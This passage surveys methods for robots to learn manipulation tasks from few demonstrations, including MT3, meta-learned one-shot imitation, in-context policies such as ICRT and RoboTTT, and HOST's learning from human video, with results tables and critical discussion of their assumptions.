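In *Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration*, Hristov, Angelov and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to apply the principle to camera images. They used remote control to make a robot put a cube on a cup, put a cube in a bowl, and turn two cups to face each other. They recorded 20 demonstrations of each task, varying the position of the reference object and the starting position of the gripper. People labelled the beginning and end of each demonstration with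 pairs of words such as "off" and "on", and a neural network learned to represent the relation between the two objects in the images.

The researchers then had the system predict the gripper's final position and rotation in ten further demonstrations of each task. It predicted the position more accurately for "on" and "in" than for "facing". For "facing", it predicted roll and pitch, the two rotation axes that determine whether the cups point the right way, more reliably than the third rotation axis or the position. The system had thus learned which axes the teachers controlled closely, although a low error shows only that an axis was predictable. If a teacher had always approached from the same height out of habit, the height would have been predictable too.

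Hristov and colleagues applied the same principle to the steps of a task. An object moved from the left of another to its right may pass in front of it in one demonstration and behind it in the next. The learner kept only the steps that occurred in every demonstration, which left just the move from left to right. In simulation, the inferred plans came closer to the true ones with more demonstrations.

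### How many demonstrations the principle needs

*Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. Its system, SPECTRA, scores how precisely a robot performs a task. To do this, it must first learn which relations between objects the task fixes. The position and rotation of one object relative to another can vary in six independent directions. SPECTRA treats a direction as fixed if the spread across demonstrations moves points on the object by less than about 4 millimetres. The researchers compared the number of directions SPECTRA found to be fixed with the number each task really fixes, across seven simulated tasks.

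| Demonstrations per task | Correct counts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 82.4% |
| 10 | 92.6% |
| 30 | 94.3% |
| 70 | 96.0% |

The errors with five demonstrations arise because SPECTRA measures variation as deviations from the average, which add up to zero. K demonstrations can therefore reveal at most K − 1 directions of variation. Five demonstrations reveal at most four, so at least two of the six directions look fixed even if the task leaves them free. With two demonstrations, at least five look fixed. A learner that follows the variability principle will thus copy too much from very few demonstrations, and it needs at least seven before all six directions could appear free.

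A robot that copies too much from its demonstrations can become inflexible or even unable to do the task. *K-VIL* (2022) describes a system that extracts geometric constraints from whatever stays the same across demonstrations. With too few demonstrations, the robot failed at two tasks because it could not satisfy all the constraints it had inferred. An additional demonstration removed the unnecessary ones.

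These conditions favoured the principle, because a script generated SPECTRA's demonstrations and randomised the objects' starting positions and orientations. But the script always gripped a cube within 0.2 millimetres of its centre, so SPECTRA treated a centred grip as part of the task. When a real arm stacked the cubes successfully but held the cube 4 to 7 millimetres off centre, its score fell slightly, from about 0.99 to 0.95. Genua and colleagues also point out that if every demonstration placed a can with its label towards the user, that orientation would become a requirement. They see this as a way to teach preferences, which it is if the user wants to read the label. But the recordings would look the same if the teacher simply picked up the can that way round. Teachers may also vary something they care about, and the principle would then wrongly treat it as irrelevant.

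Researchers have tried to reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing the frames more carefully. In *The Art of Imitation*, von Hartz, Welschehold and colleagues (2024) say that task-parameterised models generalise poorly from fewer than a handful of demonstrations. Their method finds candidate frames in camera images with a pretrained vision network, cuts each demonstration into separate skills at the points where the hand nearly stops, and selects the relevant frames for each skill. Grasping a bottle and pouring from it can therefore use different frames. They report learning long tasks from five demonstrations, with a twentyfold improvement in data efficiency on a set of simulated tasks.

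### One demonstration and one object

With a single demonstration, the spread is zero in every frame, so the bowl, the jug and the corner of the table all look equally important. A robot that learns from one demonstration therefore needs a stronger assumption. A common one is that the task consists of a motion relative to one object, and that only part of the motion matters. To plug in a lamp, a person can bring the plug to the socket along almost any path, but has to push it in along a particular one. So the robot can plan its own path to the point where the interaction starts, a step called alignment, and then replay the recorded interaction.

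The largest test of this idea is *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the journal *Science Robotics*. Its method, Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3), works in five steps:

1. The teacher moves the gripper to where the interaction should begin, and only then starts recording. Each recording comes with a short description, such as "open bottle".
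2. In a new scene, the robot uses the object's name to find it in the camera image and extracts its three-dimensional shape. It discards the rest of the image.
3. It retrieves one stored demonstration. It first keeps those whose description names the same kind of manipulation, then picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and orientation.
4. It estimates how the object has moved and turned since that demonstration, applies the same change to the gripper's recorded starting position, and plans a path there.
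5. It replays the recorded velocities of the gripper.

Pretrained vision networks find the object and estimate its pose, but the robot needs no training for the new task. To teach it another task, a person only has to add a recording.

This design prevents many of the errors that behaviour cloning makes. The robot can't copy incidental details of the approach, because the recording doesn't include it, and a blue towel in the background can't affect the replay. But the description names the object, so MT3 never has to infer whether the bowl or the jug mattered. The retrieval step compares only shape and pose, so a teacher who wants only green balls can't show this by gripping a green one and has to put "green" in the object's name before the demonstration.

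### What the trials found

Dreczkowski and colleagues first ran 3,450 trials on a real robot to find out which parts of the method help. They tested all four combinations of two ways to carry out alignment (behaviour cloning, or retrieval and pose estimation) and two ways to carry out the interaction (cloning or replay), and compared them with a single network that learned the whole movement by cloning. For a fair comparison, they generated 1,000 simulated approaches per demonstration for every network that had to learn alignment. In each trial, the object could lie anywhere in an area of 80 by 45 centimetres and be turned by up to 180 degrees.

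In one experiment, the robot learned 12 tasks from between one and 50 demonstrations each. MT3 with three demonstrations per task outperformed every other method, even when the others had 50. The same was true on eight tasks with unfamiliar objects. The robot attempted each task only three times per condition, so individual success rates are imprecise, but MT3 also outperformed the other methods in a second experiment, which spread 150 demonstrations over 10, 30 or 50 tasks. Cloning alignment and interaction separately generally worked better than cloning the whole movement with the same kind of network, so splitting the movement helps even without replay. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, the split improved data efficiency about tenfold.

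As the number of demonstrations per task rose from 10 to 50, the single network improved faster than the split methods, which levelled off. It also benefited from variety, performing about as well after 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as after 600 spread over 12. MT3 can't pool information across demonstrations because it uses one recording at a time. Its success on familiar objects fell when there were more objects of each kind, because the retrieval step sometimes selected a recording of a different object in a similar position over one of the same object in a different position. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single network to overtake the split methods eventually, but it did not do so within the range they tested.

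They then taught the robot 1,000 tasks with one demonstration each. The tasks involved 402 objects and included folding shorts, hanging up mugs and putting a coin in a piggy bank. Recording took 17 hours, or about a minute per task. The robot attempted each task twice, with the object in a new position, turned by up to 45 degrees, and surrounded by 5 to 20 other items. It succeeded in 78.25% of these 2,000 trials, and in 68% of another 200 trials with unfamiliar objects of the same kinds. It succeeded more than 80% of the time at grasping, placing, stirring and wiping, which tolerate small errors.

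An expert who examined the failures on the 1,000 taught tasks attributed 23.9% to errors in estimating the object's pose, 22.3% to retrieving an unsuitable demonstration, 20.2% to a held object sitting differently in the gripper than during the demonstration, and 19.5% to failure to separate the object from its surroundings. Most failures came from perception, or from a starting condition that the replay couldn't correct. The 78.25% success rate is weaker evidence than it appears that the robot can infer what the teacher meant, because these trials tested whether it could carry out a named manipulation on a named object.

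### Where the assumptions fail

*What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) groups task-parameterised models with MT3 as methods that give up generality for data efficiency. The generality they lose is fairly easy to predict from their assumptions.

MT3 grasps an object as the teacher did. If the teacher picked up a mug by its handle, the robot will reach for the next mug's handle even when that handle is against a wall. It has no representation of why the teacher chose that grasp, so it can't decide whether grasping the rim would work. Dreczkowski and colleagues did not test scenes in which other objects blocked the recorded motion, but they think replay would probably cause collisions there. MT3 also can't produce a motion between two recorded ones, so if a new box needs a movement halfway between those for two familiar boxes, the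 robot picks one of the two.

Tasks defined by several objects together are a problem for the one-object assumption. For example, no motion relative to a single plate can express placing a cup midway between two plates. Pouring is similarly difficult because the kettle's spout has to meet the container's edge, and a container of another shape may require a different motion. Task-parameterised models can combine several frames, but they then need several demonstrations to determine how to weight them. Dreczkowski and colleagues suggest adding an existing method that adapts the motion to the relative position of two objects.

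Even with one object, the relevant part may be small. MT3 aligns objects by their overall shape. A kettle is nearly symmetrical apart from its spout, so the robot sometimes approached it from the wrong side. It also matched the overall shape of an unfamiliar cash register but missed the card slot. In effect, the method treats the whole object as defining the task, whereas the teacher cared about the slot.

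Some tasks lie outside these hypothesis spaces. A frame of reference cannot describe "throw away the mouldy fruit", which depends on appearance, or "put out one fork per guest", which depends on a number.

Supporters of built-in structure reply that people can at least see and check these assumptions. MT3 can overlay the shape from the demonstration on the shape in the new scene, so a user can notice a kettle facing the wrong way and stop the robot before it moves. During the interaction, the robot follows a recording that the user can watch. A task-parameterised model has a weight for each object at each stage, so a person can check whether the jug counts as much as the bowl. By contrast, researchers had to run tests that deliberately crossed camera viewpoint and instruction to find out that a trained network followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

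The reply is convincing for perception errors and failures an engineer can foresee, but less so when the robot has inferred the wrong goal. If someone demonstrates placing a cup next to a plate but means "within the guest's reach", the overlay will show a perfect match with the plate, and the user will discover the mistake only when the guest sits somewhere else.

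## The view that robots should learn from many tasks how to read a demonstration

Some researchers would rather have a robot learn through practice what a task can depend on than have an engineer decide this in advance by building structure into the robot. A robot that has practised hundreds of tasks, and learned what each demonstration meant, has evidence about which details usually matter. It can use this evidence as a task prior when someone shows it a new task. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn.

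This approach requires collecting training tasks, but nobody has to list the objects or positions that might matter. A task can depend on anything the camera records, such as the colour of a ball or the number of guests at a table, as long as some of the training tasks depended on it too.

### Practising on pairs of demonstrations

Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, set out the training procedure on which later work builds. It requires many tasks and at least two demonstrations of each, with the objects in different places. One round of training goes as follows:

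1. Pick a task at random, and two of its demonstrations, d and d′.
2. Give the policy the whole of d, together with one observation o from d′.
3. Compare the policy's output with the action a that the teacher took at that moment in d′.
4. Adjust the network's weights θ to reduce the difference.

With squared error, the objective is

minimise over θ: the average, over tasks and pairs (d, d′), of Σ ‖π_θ(o, d) − a‖²

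where the sum runs over the moments (o, a) of d′. Reproducing d does not lower this error, because the policy has to act in the scene of d′. Suppose the task is to drop a spoon into a bowl, and the bowl stands to the left of a jug in d and to the right of it in d′. A policy that repeats the hand's path from d will miss, and so will one that always goes to the left of the jug. Only what the two recordings share helps.

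Whoever sorts the recordings into tasks therefore decides which details count as incidental. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey of the field up to September 2026. Treating every recording labelled "put the object away" as the same task can preserve the destination but discard the teacher's preferences about grasp or route.

The objective also has a Bayesian interpretation. Given enough data and a large enough network, the best output is an average of the actions that the training tasks call for in the new scene. Each task's weight in this average is its probability given the demonstration and the scene:

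P(task | d, o) ∝ P(task) × P(d | task) × P(o | task)

P(task), the task prior, is how often the task occurred in training. P(d | task) reflects how the training teachers chose their demonstrations. P(o | task) reflects how often scenes like the current one appeared with that task.

In the green ball example, "any ball" might have occurred four times as often in training as each of the other three readings. If the training teachers picked at random among the acceptable objects, "any ball" has a probability of 0.44 after one green ball, as calculated earlier. If they instead always gripped the nearest acceptable object, and the green ball was the nearest object of all, the grip is equally likely under every reading. The probability of "any ball" is then 0.57, its share of the training tasks. A network can learn this habit from the recordings, whereas using the size principle requires an assumption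 about how teachers choose.

A policy that averages possible actions may reach for the space between two objects when either could be the target. Systems that model the whole distribution of actions avoid this.

P(o | task) causes more serious problems. If each training scene appears with only one task, the policy can infer the task from the scene and ignore the demonstration, just as vision-language-action models learn to ignore their instructions.

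### Reading the whole demonstration

Duan and colleagues tested their procedure on a simulated arm that stacks blocks. Each task is a layout of 2 to 10 blocks, such as four towers of two blocks with A on B, C on D, E on F and G on H. A hand-written program produced 1,000 demonstrations for each of 140 training layouts, and the researchers kept another 43 layouts for testing. The network received the block positions as numbers rather than images.

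It relies on soft attention, which lets a network select from a list of any length. The network gives each item i a score wᵢ, turns the scores into weights exp(wᵢ) / Σ exp(wⱼ), and takes the weighted average of the items. The computation has three stages:

1. A demonstration network randomly discards 95% of the recorded moments and encodes the rest, relating each block to the others.
2. A context network uses the current scene to select the relevant moments of the demonstration, and then the relevant blocks in the scene. Its output has a fixed size, however long the demonstration is and however many blocks there are.
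3. A manipulation network turns this output into the next action.

The fixed size forces the network to leave out most of the demonstration. In a task with six stacking operations, the attention concentrated on about six stretches of the recording.

The table gives success rates on the test layouts. For comparison, Duan and colleagues trained a second network that received only the final layout of the blocks.

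| Stacking operations | Program that gave the demonstrations | Network with whole demonstration | Network with final layout only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| 6 | 49.4% | 50.6% | 35.9% |
| 7 | 46.5% | 36.5% | 32.0% |
| 8 | 29.0% | 18.0% | 20.0% |

On tasks of up to six operations, the network did about as well as its teacher. Both became less reliable on longer tasks, mostly because of accidents they could not recover from, such as knocking a block off the table. A version trained by plain behaviour cloning built a wrong layout in at most 1.1% of runs, although some runs that ended in an accident might otherwise have produced a wrong layout too. The network that saw only the final layout usually did worse on the longer tasks, even though that layout fully identifies the task. Duan and colleagues suggest that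 it had trouble deciding which block to stack first, which a full demonstration shows.

The experiment was an easy test of inferring intentions, because the network never had to choose between two interpretations that both fit a test demonstration. In every training task, the only thing that mattered was which block went on which, and the network learned to find this information in layouts it had never seen.

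How well a network generalised also depended on how closely the researchers had matched its design to the family of tasks. In a simpler experiment, a point had to move to one of ten landmarks after a single new demonstration. A general-purpose recurrent network succeeded in 50.5% of tests, and a network with attention over the landmarks succeeded in 85.9%. A third network, which used only the end of the demonstration, succeeded every time.

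### Adapting the weights with a gradient step

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, kept the pairs of demonstrations but briefly trained the policy on the first one instead of giving it to the policy as an input. A single training step on one recording would normally achieve little, so their method searches for initial weights from which one step is enough.

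Let L(θ; d) be the squared error of a policy with weights θ on demonstration d. An inner loop adapts the weights to task i with a gradient step of size α:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ; dᵢ)

An outer loop then chooses the initial weights so that the adapted policies do well on the second demonstration of each task:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(θ′ᵢ; d′ᵢ)

The outer loop accounts for how changing the initial weights would change the result of the inner step. If adapting to d makes the policy follow the jug, the error on d′ is high, and the outer loop changes the initial weights so that adapting to the same kind of demonstration makes the policy follow the bowl.

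Finn and colleagues trained a real robot arm on about 1,300 demonstrations with roughly 100 objects. In the test, the robot saw a single demonstration with unfamiliar objects, then had to place an item in the correct one of three containers, which were in new positions. It succeeded in 90% of trials. A recurrent network that took the demonstration as input succeeded in 25%, as did a network that took only the demonstration's final image, and both put the item in an arbitrary container.

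The inner loop needs the teacher's actions, which a video does not record. For videos, Finn and colleagues replaced the inner error with Σ ‖W y + b‖², where y is the activity of the network's last hidden layer. Reducing this quantity matters only for its effect on the policy's weights, and the outer loop learns W and b that make the resulting weights useful. With video alone, success on the real robot fell to 68%. These videos showed the robot's own arm under remote control, which avoids the embodiment gap that a video of a person would add.

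### Compressing the demonstration into a vector

A robot that adapts its weights has to store a separate copy for every task it needs to remember. *Task-Embedded Control Networks for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (James, Bloesch and Davison, 2018) avoids this by turning each demonstration into a short vector, 20 numbers long in the simulations. One network computes the vector from the first and last images of the demonstration. A second network takes the vector and the current camera image and outputs the action. If there are several demonstrations, the robot averages their vectors.

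The networks train together on the paired objective and on a further error that arranges the vectors. All vectors have length one, so the dot product of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. Let s be the vector of one demonstration, s₁ the average vector of its own task and s₂ that of another task. The extra error is

max(0, 0.1 − s·s₁ + s·s₂)

If s·s₁ is 0.80 and s·s₂ is 0.75, the error is 0.05, and training pushes the two tasks apart. The error reaches zero once s·s₂ falls to 0.70. In a simulated test where the robot had to reach for the correct one of three colours, it succeeded 86% of the time with this term and 10% without it. At this scale, pairing demonstrations was not enough to make the robot use them properly.

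James and colleagues also repeated a simulated test from Finn and colleagues in which a robot must push the correct one of two objects to a target. The figures below are for video-only demonstrations.

| Use of the demonstration | One demonstration | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network takes it all as input | 34.2% | 32.0% |
| Network takes its final image as input | 57.0% | 59.0% |
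| Gradient step on the weights | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Short vector | 77.3% | 80.9% |

In 2018, then, networks that take in the whole demonstration looked like the weakest option for robots that work from images, but the comparison depended on the amount of data. Finn and colleagues note that earlier work had trained such networks on 10,000 demonstrations or more, and they call the networks' poor results on much smaller datasets unsurprising.

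The short vector also discards what happens between the first and last images, so a teacher cannot use it to show a particular way of doing the task.

### Demonstrations as prompts

Large language models made it common to teach by example without changing the model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied this to a real robot with a system called ICRT. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which processes a sequence of items called tokens and can use information from any earlier token.

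ICRT turns each recorded moment into two tokens, one for the camera images and the arm's position and one for the action. Training joins several recordings of the same task, usually up to five, into one sequence of 512 moments. The prompt consists of a random number of recordings from the start of the sequence, with a minimum of one. The network learns to predict the teacher's next 16 actions at each moment after the prompt. This is Duan and colleagues' objective with the prompt in place of d. ICRT no longer requires an architecture designed around blocks, and the robot can take one demonstration or several.

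Fu and colleagues tested ICRT on six pick-and-place tasks and six poking tasks. The movements had appeared in training, but the objects or combinations were new. The scenes differed from those in the prompt, and most contained distracting objects. ICRT scored 79.2% on average, with half a point given for a correct grasp without a correct placement. Two existing robot models scored below 10% after further training on the same data, and a version of ICRT that received a goal image scored 20%.

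Two variants of ICRT show how easily such a policy comes to ignore its prompt:

- Fu and colleagues trained one version only on about 2,000 recordings from DROID, a large public collection in which many scenes allow a single task. It made no progress on any test task. A version trained only on their own 1,098 recordings, in which every scene allowed more than two tasks, scored 73.3%. The two collections also differ in their objects and movements, so the scenes may not account for the whole difference.
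- In another version, the training error also covered the actions inside the prompt. The score fell to 22.5%. Fu and colleagues suspect that this forces the network to guess the task from the scene, because nothing comes before the first recording, and that it then stops attending to the prompt.

Even the full system had trouble when a distracting object had the same colour as the target but a different shape. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the part of the network that processes images, but a policy that identified the target by colour would make the same mistake.

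Researchers were still building on ICRT in 2026. *A Hierarchical Spatiotemporal Action Tokenizer for In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2026) keeps its formulation and focuses on how to turn actions into tokens. In *ContextFlow*, Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026) replaced step-by-step prediction with flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it into a whole stretch of movement. Their policy first compresses the demonstration into a fixed number of vectors. On four simulated tasks absent from training, it succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 38.5% for ICRT and 44.5% for a vision-language-action model that received only a written instruction. After further training on one demonstration of each task, the vision-language-action model reached 72.5%, about the same as ContextFlow achieved by reading the demonstration without retraining.

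Part of the improvement over ICRT came from better movement. When Ding and colleagues gave a step-by-step policy and a flow-matching policy the same image processing and the same pretrained starting point, the flow-matching policy did better by 10.5 percentage points. ICRT often reached close to the target object but missed it.

### Writing the demonstration into fast weights

A transformer keeps its whole history in memory, so each new action takes longer to compute as the history grows. This limits how long a demonstration can be. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, July 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that returns to the earlier approach of changing the network's weights. It handles about 8,000 time steps, or nearly five minutes, and the time to compute each action stays constant.

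RoboTTT adds small networks to the part of a vision-language-action model that produces actions. Their weights W, called fast weights, change while the robot runs, whereas the rest of the model stays fixed after training. For each token, the model computes a key K, a value V and a query Q. It takes a gradient step that teaches the small network f to return the value when given the key, and then looks something up with the query:

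W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇‖f(K_t) − V_t‖²

output_t = f(Q_t), with the new weights W_t

Here η is the step size. As in the method of Finn and colleagues, an outer loop learns the initial weights. It also learns how to compute K, V and Q, and therefore what to store. But the inner step happens at every moment and changes only the small networks. It does not compare anything with a teacher's actions, so the robot can use a recording that has no actions, such as a video of a person working by hand.

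Jiang and colleagues tested one-shot imitation on assembling toy circuits. The 80 circuits differed in their components, order of assembly and number of pieces, and 20 were used for training and 60 for testing. Each training sequence was a video of a person building a circuit, followed by a recording of the robot building the same one from a different starting arrangement. Only the robot's actions counted towards the error. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so the robot could learn which circuit to build only from the video.

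After one video of an unfamiliar circuit, RoboTTT completed 6 of 10 assemblies and scored 65% on average when partial completion was counted. A model with the same long history but a simpler memory, which does not use gradient steps, completed none and scored 33%. It picked up the wrong components or assembled them in the wrong order. With only ten trials per model, RoboTTT's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but a gap this large between the models would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such comparisons. When written instructions specified the circuit, RoboTTT completed 13 of 20 unfamiliar assemblies. This is close to its success rate with video, which suggests that reading the video was not the main difficulty.

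Pretraining with a longer history also helped. When the circuit was specified in writing, the average score over three assembly tasks was 43.9% for a model pretrained on 1,000 moments at a time and 71.5% for one pretrained on 8,000. These tasks also test memory and recovery from mistakes, so the gain does not measure improvement in one-shot imitation.

### The variants in use in 2026

The survey by Huang and colleagues covers 412 works, 197 of which appeared in the first nine months of 2026. It classes 123 of them as policies that turn a demonstration or other context directly into actions, and 24 as methods that transfer a demonstrated motion geometrically, as MT3 does. The general training objective it gives is still the one from 2017, in which two recordings share a task and the error is computed on the second. The type of error now varies, and flow matching is one option.

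The survey's main table of such policies lists 12 systems that interpret demonstrations with fixed weights. The first three rows below group these systems by how they use the demonstration.

| Use of the demonstration | Systems in the survey | Early counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to the relevant parts of the recording | 4, including ICRT | Duan and colleagues, 2017 |
| Encode it in a learned representation | 6, including the Behavior Prompting Policy | James and colleagues, 2018 |
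| Rewrite it as text or symbols for a language model | 2 | None of the three |
| Write it into fast weights | RoboTTT and WAM-TTT | Finn and colleagues, 2017 |

These counterparts are loose because the 2026 representations usually keep many more than 20 numbers, often including the positions of matching points on the objects. Several other systems retrieve the most relevant recordings from a larger store, then attend to or replay them. The general-purpose models GEN-1.5 and S1 also accept demonstrations as prompts.

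### What the training tasks leave out

The main objection to a learned prior is that it covers only the kinds of ambiguity present in training. Suppose that, among the training tasks consistent with picking up a green ball, 90% were "any ball" and 10% were "green ball", and teachers chose at random among the acceptable objects. If a person who wants only green balls keeps picking them up, the probability of "green ball" rises from 0.10 to 0.25 after one demonstration, 0.50 after two and 0.75 after three. But if colour never mattered in training, that probability starts at zero and stays there, however many green balls the person picks up.

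The experiments show limits of this kind. James and colleagues trained their robot on bowls, and most of its failures on the real arm involved cups or plates. They would not expect a robot trained to place things in containers to learn pushing from a few demonstrations. Fu and colleagues say it is unclear how ICRT could generalise to entirely new kinds of movement, and Ding and colleagues limit their claim to new objects and arrangements in tasks that resemble the training tasks. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes a test of the REGENT system on simulated robot bodies absent from training. In that test, replaying the actions from similar recorded moments worked better than the trained network.

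Hand-built structure also has gaps, such as MT3's inability to distinguish colours, but an engineer can find them by examining the design. The gaps in a learned prior depend on thousands of recordings, and a user may discover one only when the robot does the wrong thing with no sign of uncertainty.

Defenders of the approach answer that training should be more varied. Duan and colleagues expected that training on a much greater variety of tasks would produce a general system able to turn any demonstration into a robust policy. Finn and colleagues also predicted substantial gains from more diverse demonstrations. On this view, gaps in the training tasks should be filled by recording more tasks, which is easier than redesigning a robot's software for each unforeseen task.

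Work by Ding and colleagues offers some support for this view. Their policy failed every trial of two unfamiliar tasks from a harder group before they added a larger and more diverse collection of tasks to its training. Afterward, it succeeded in 29% of those trials, and its average over four groups of tasks rose from 36.8% to 43.0%, although success in one of the easier groups fell from 64% to 55%. It is unclear from the success rates whether the added recordings taught the policy to interpret demonstrations better or simply to move better.

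More recordings help with ambiguity only if they include situations where the robot needs the demonstration to know which task to do. DROID probably has more visual variety than the recordings Fu and colleagues made, yet the version of ICRT trained on DROID alone made no progress on their tests. The full system, trained on DROID and then on their own recordings, scored slightly higher than the version without DROID (79.2% against 73.3%), so the extra variety may help a robot that also practises in such situations. But no collection can include every combination of relevant features. If each of 20 features may or may not matter, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. The reply therefore depends on networks learning something more general than a list of familiar tasks, such as how to tell from any demonstration which features the teacher was attending to. The circuit experiment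 is limited evidence that they can, since a robot trained on 20 circuits could build others. But the new circuits differed from the old ones only in components, order and number of pieces, and the robot had practised with all three kinds of variation.

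## Reading the task from a human video

In most of the experiments so far, a person gave the demonstration by guiding or steering the robot's own arm. Filming someone doing the task by hand is easier, but the video has no joint angles or gripper commands for behaviour cloning to copy, and it doesn't show how hard the person pressed. The person also has a different body from the robot and works at a different speed, and the camera is rarely where the robot's cameras are. Researchers call the difference in body and viewpoint the embodiment gap.

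The gap makes a demonstration harder to interpret as well as to reproduce. Suppose a person puts two fingers through a mug's handle, tilts the mug to look inside, and sets it on a shelf. A robot with a two-jawed gripper cannot copy the two-finger grip, and it does not need to copy the look inside. It has to decide which parts of the motion belong to the task and which come from having a human hand. Some details could be either, since the person may have held the handle because fingers fit through it or to keep the rim clean.

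One solution is to define the task by what happens to the objects. *Vision-based Manipulation from Single Human Video with Open-World Object Graphs* (Zhu, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, a system that turns one video into a plan about objects, which the robot's policy then follows. In *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL Using One Human Demonstration*, Lum (2025) extracts the object's path from the video and rewards a simulated robot for moving the object along it. The robot learns how to do this by trial and error, using the person's hand only as a hint about where to start. An object's path looks much the same whether a person or a robot moves it. But the path includes any pointless detour the person made, and a task such as waving to a guest has no object to track.

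### Early systems

*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of learning manipulation by watching one human performance back to *Learning by Watching* (Kuniyoshi, Inaba and Inoue, 1994). In that earlier work, a robot watched a person assemble blocks, divided the performance into operations, and worked out which operations depended on which. This gave it a symbolic plan that it could carry out from a different starting arrangement. The plan described operations on blocks, so it left out the exact path of the hand. But this approach required the researchers to specify in advance what the system could recognise.

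Yu, Finn and colleagues replaced the hand-written recognition with training in *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning* (2018). They kept the two nested loops of Finn and colleagues' earlier method, but the inner loop adapts the policy to a human video, while the outer loop tests the adapted policy on a robot demonstration of the same task:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_ψ(θ; human video)

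choose θ and ψ to minimise the error of θ′ on the robot demonstration

The outer loop also learns the inner error, L_ψ, as in Finn and colleagues' version for videos. Here L_ψ is a small network with weights ψ. It takes in the policy's internal activity over successive frames, because a single frame of a hand above a box doesn't show whether the person is about to push the box or lift it. The outer error depends only on the robot's actions, so using details of the human arm that don't help to predict those actions doesn't reduce that error.

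Vid2Robot (2024) takes the video as an input to the policy and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The network compresses the video into a limited number of tokens and uses attention to select the ones relevant to the robot's current observations. Two additional loss terms encourage the network to represent human and robot recordings in the same way. The first matches a frame to its closest counterpart in the other recording, matches that counterpart back, and penalizes the network if the result is not the original frame. The second links the video to a written description of the task.

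Chen and colleagues argue that policies of this type can easily treat the video as background. In training, the policy predicts what the robot did over a fixed period, and the length of that period is unrelated to how far the person gets in the video. Their system, HOST (July 2026), changes what the policy has to predict.

### Following progress instead of the clock

Suppose a person takes two seconds to reach a jug and eight to pour, while the robot takes ten seconds for each. Halfway through both recordings, the person has been pouring for three seconds and the robot has only just reached the jug. Stretching the video to the length of the robot's recording would therefore pair the wrong moments.

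HOST places both recordings on a shared scale of progress through the task. A network turns each frame into a vector, and dynamic time warping looks for the best overall matching that never runs backwards in either recording. The network learns from pairs of recordings of the same task, without anyone labelling frames. Measured against corresponding moments that people marked by hand, the matching was off by 0.6% of the task on average, compared with 7.9% for matching by clock time.

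The matching determines the training target. Let r→d(t) be the video frame that corresponds to the robot's moment t, and let d→r be the matching in the other direction. The policy has to predict the robot's observations and actions at the moments

tᵢ = d→r(r→d(t) + i), for i = 0, 1, …, 31

HOST finds the robot's place in the video, takes the next 32 video frames, and looks up what the robot was doing when it reached those same stages. If the person hurried through the next part, the target covers a longer stretch of the robot's recording.

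After training, the robot no longer needs the matching procedure. It repeats the following steps until the task is finished:

1. It estimates how far it has got within a section of the video.
2. It predicts what its own cameras will see as it carries out the next part.
3. It works out the 32 actions that would produce those views.
4. It performs the actions and moves to the corresponding section of the video.

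A single network, built on a pretrained video generator, produces all three predictions. HOST deals with the embodiment gap in the second step. The predicted images show the robot's own grippers in its surroundings, so the network must keep some details from the video, such as the new position of the jug, while leaving out others, such as the person's fingers.

HOST's matching never moves backwards through a recording, so it cannot properly align one in which someone lays the fork first with one in which they lay the spoon first. HOST is therefore likely to treat the order of the steps as part of the task, even if the teacher doesn't care about it.

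### Training data and new tasks

Recordings of a person and a robot doing the same task are scarce, so Chen and colleagues trained HOST in two stages. The first used 193,462 robot trajectories covering 229 tasks, with one robot recording serving as the "video" for another. The second added 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot trajectories of the same task. HOST learned to follow demonstrations mostly from the robot data, since a version that skipped the first stage performed poorly and success on new tasks rose steadily with the amount of first-stage data.

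The researchers then tested a two-armed robot on 50 tasks that required skills absent from the training data, with one human video and 20 trials per task. The robot had at least some success on every task. The widely quoted average of 62% appears to cover only the subset on which they compared HOST with other methods. They state neither the size of that subset nor an average for all 50 tasks. They also write percentage-point gaps as percentages, so they describe a fine-tuned policy at 56% as "6% below" HOST.

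On this subset, policies that received only a written instruction succeeded at most 17% of the time. Two earlier ways of using a video, one of them Vid2Robot's, reached at most 19% with the same video and underlying network as HOST. HOST did much better than all of these, but it also received a written instruction, and the researchers did not test it on new tasks with the video alone.

They also fine-tuned the instruction-following policies on 10, 20 or 50 robot demonstrations of each new task. The best policy reached 56% with 50 demonstrations. HOST's six-point lead could be due to chance unless the subset was large. With 20 tasks, two equally good methods would differ by this much about one time in twelve. But even a tie would be a good result for HOST, because collecting 50 demonstrations and fine-tuning took at least four hours per task, whereas the human videos averaged 29 seconds. Fine-tuning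 also damaged the policies' existing skills, leaving them with between 20% and 43% of their original performance on seven earlier tasks. HOST avoids this damage because its weights stay fixed when it is given a new video.

### Where HOST's improvement comes from

To find out which parts of HOST's design mattered, the researchers built it up in two series. In the first they varied how the network used the video, and in the second they kept the video-based target and varied what the network predicted before acting.

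| Series | Version | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the video | Whole video at once | 21% |
| Use of the video | Section chosen by clock time | 29% |
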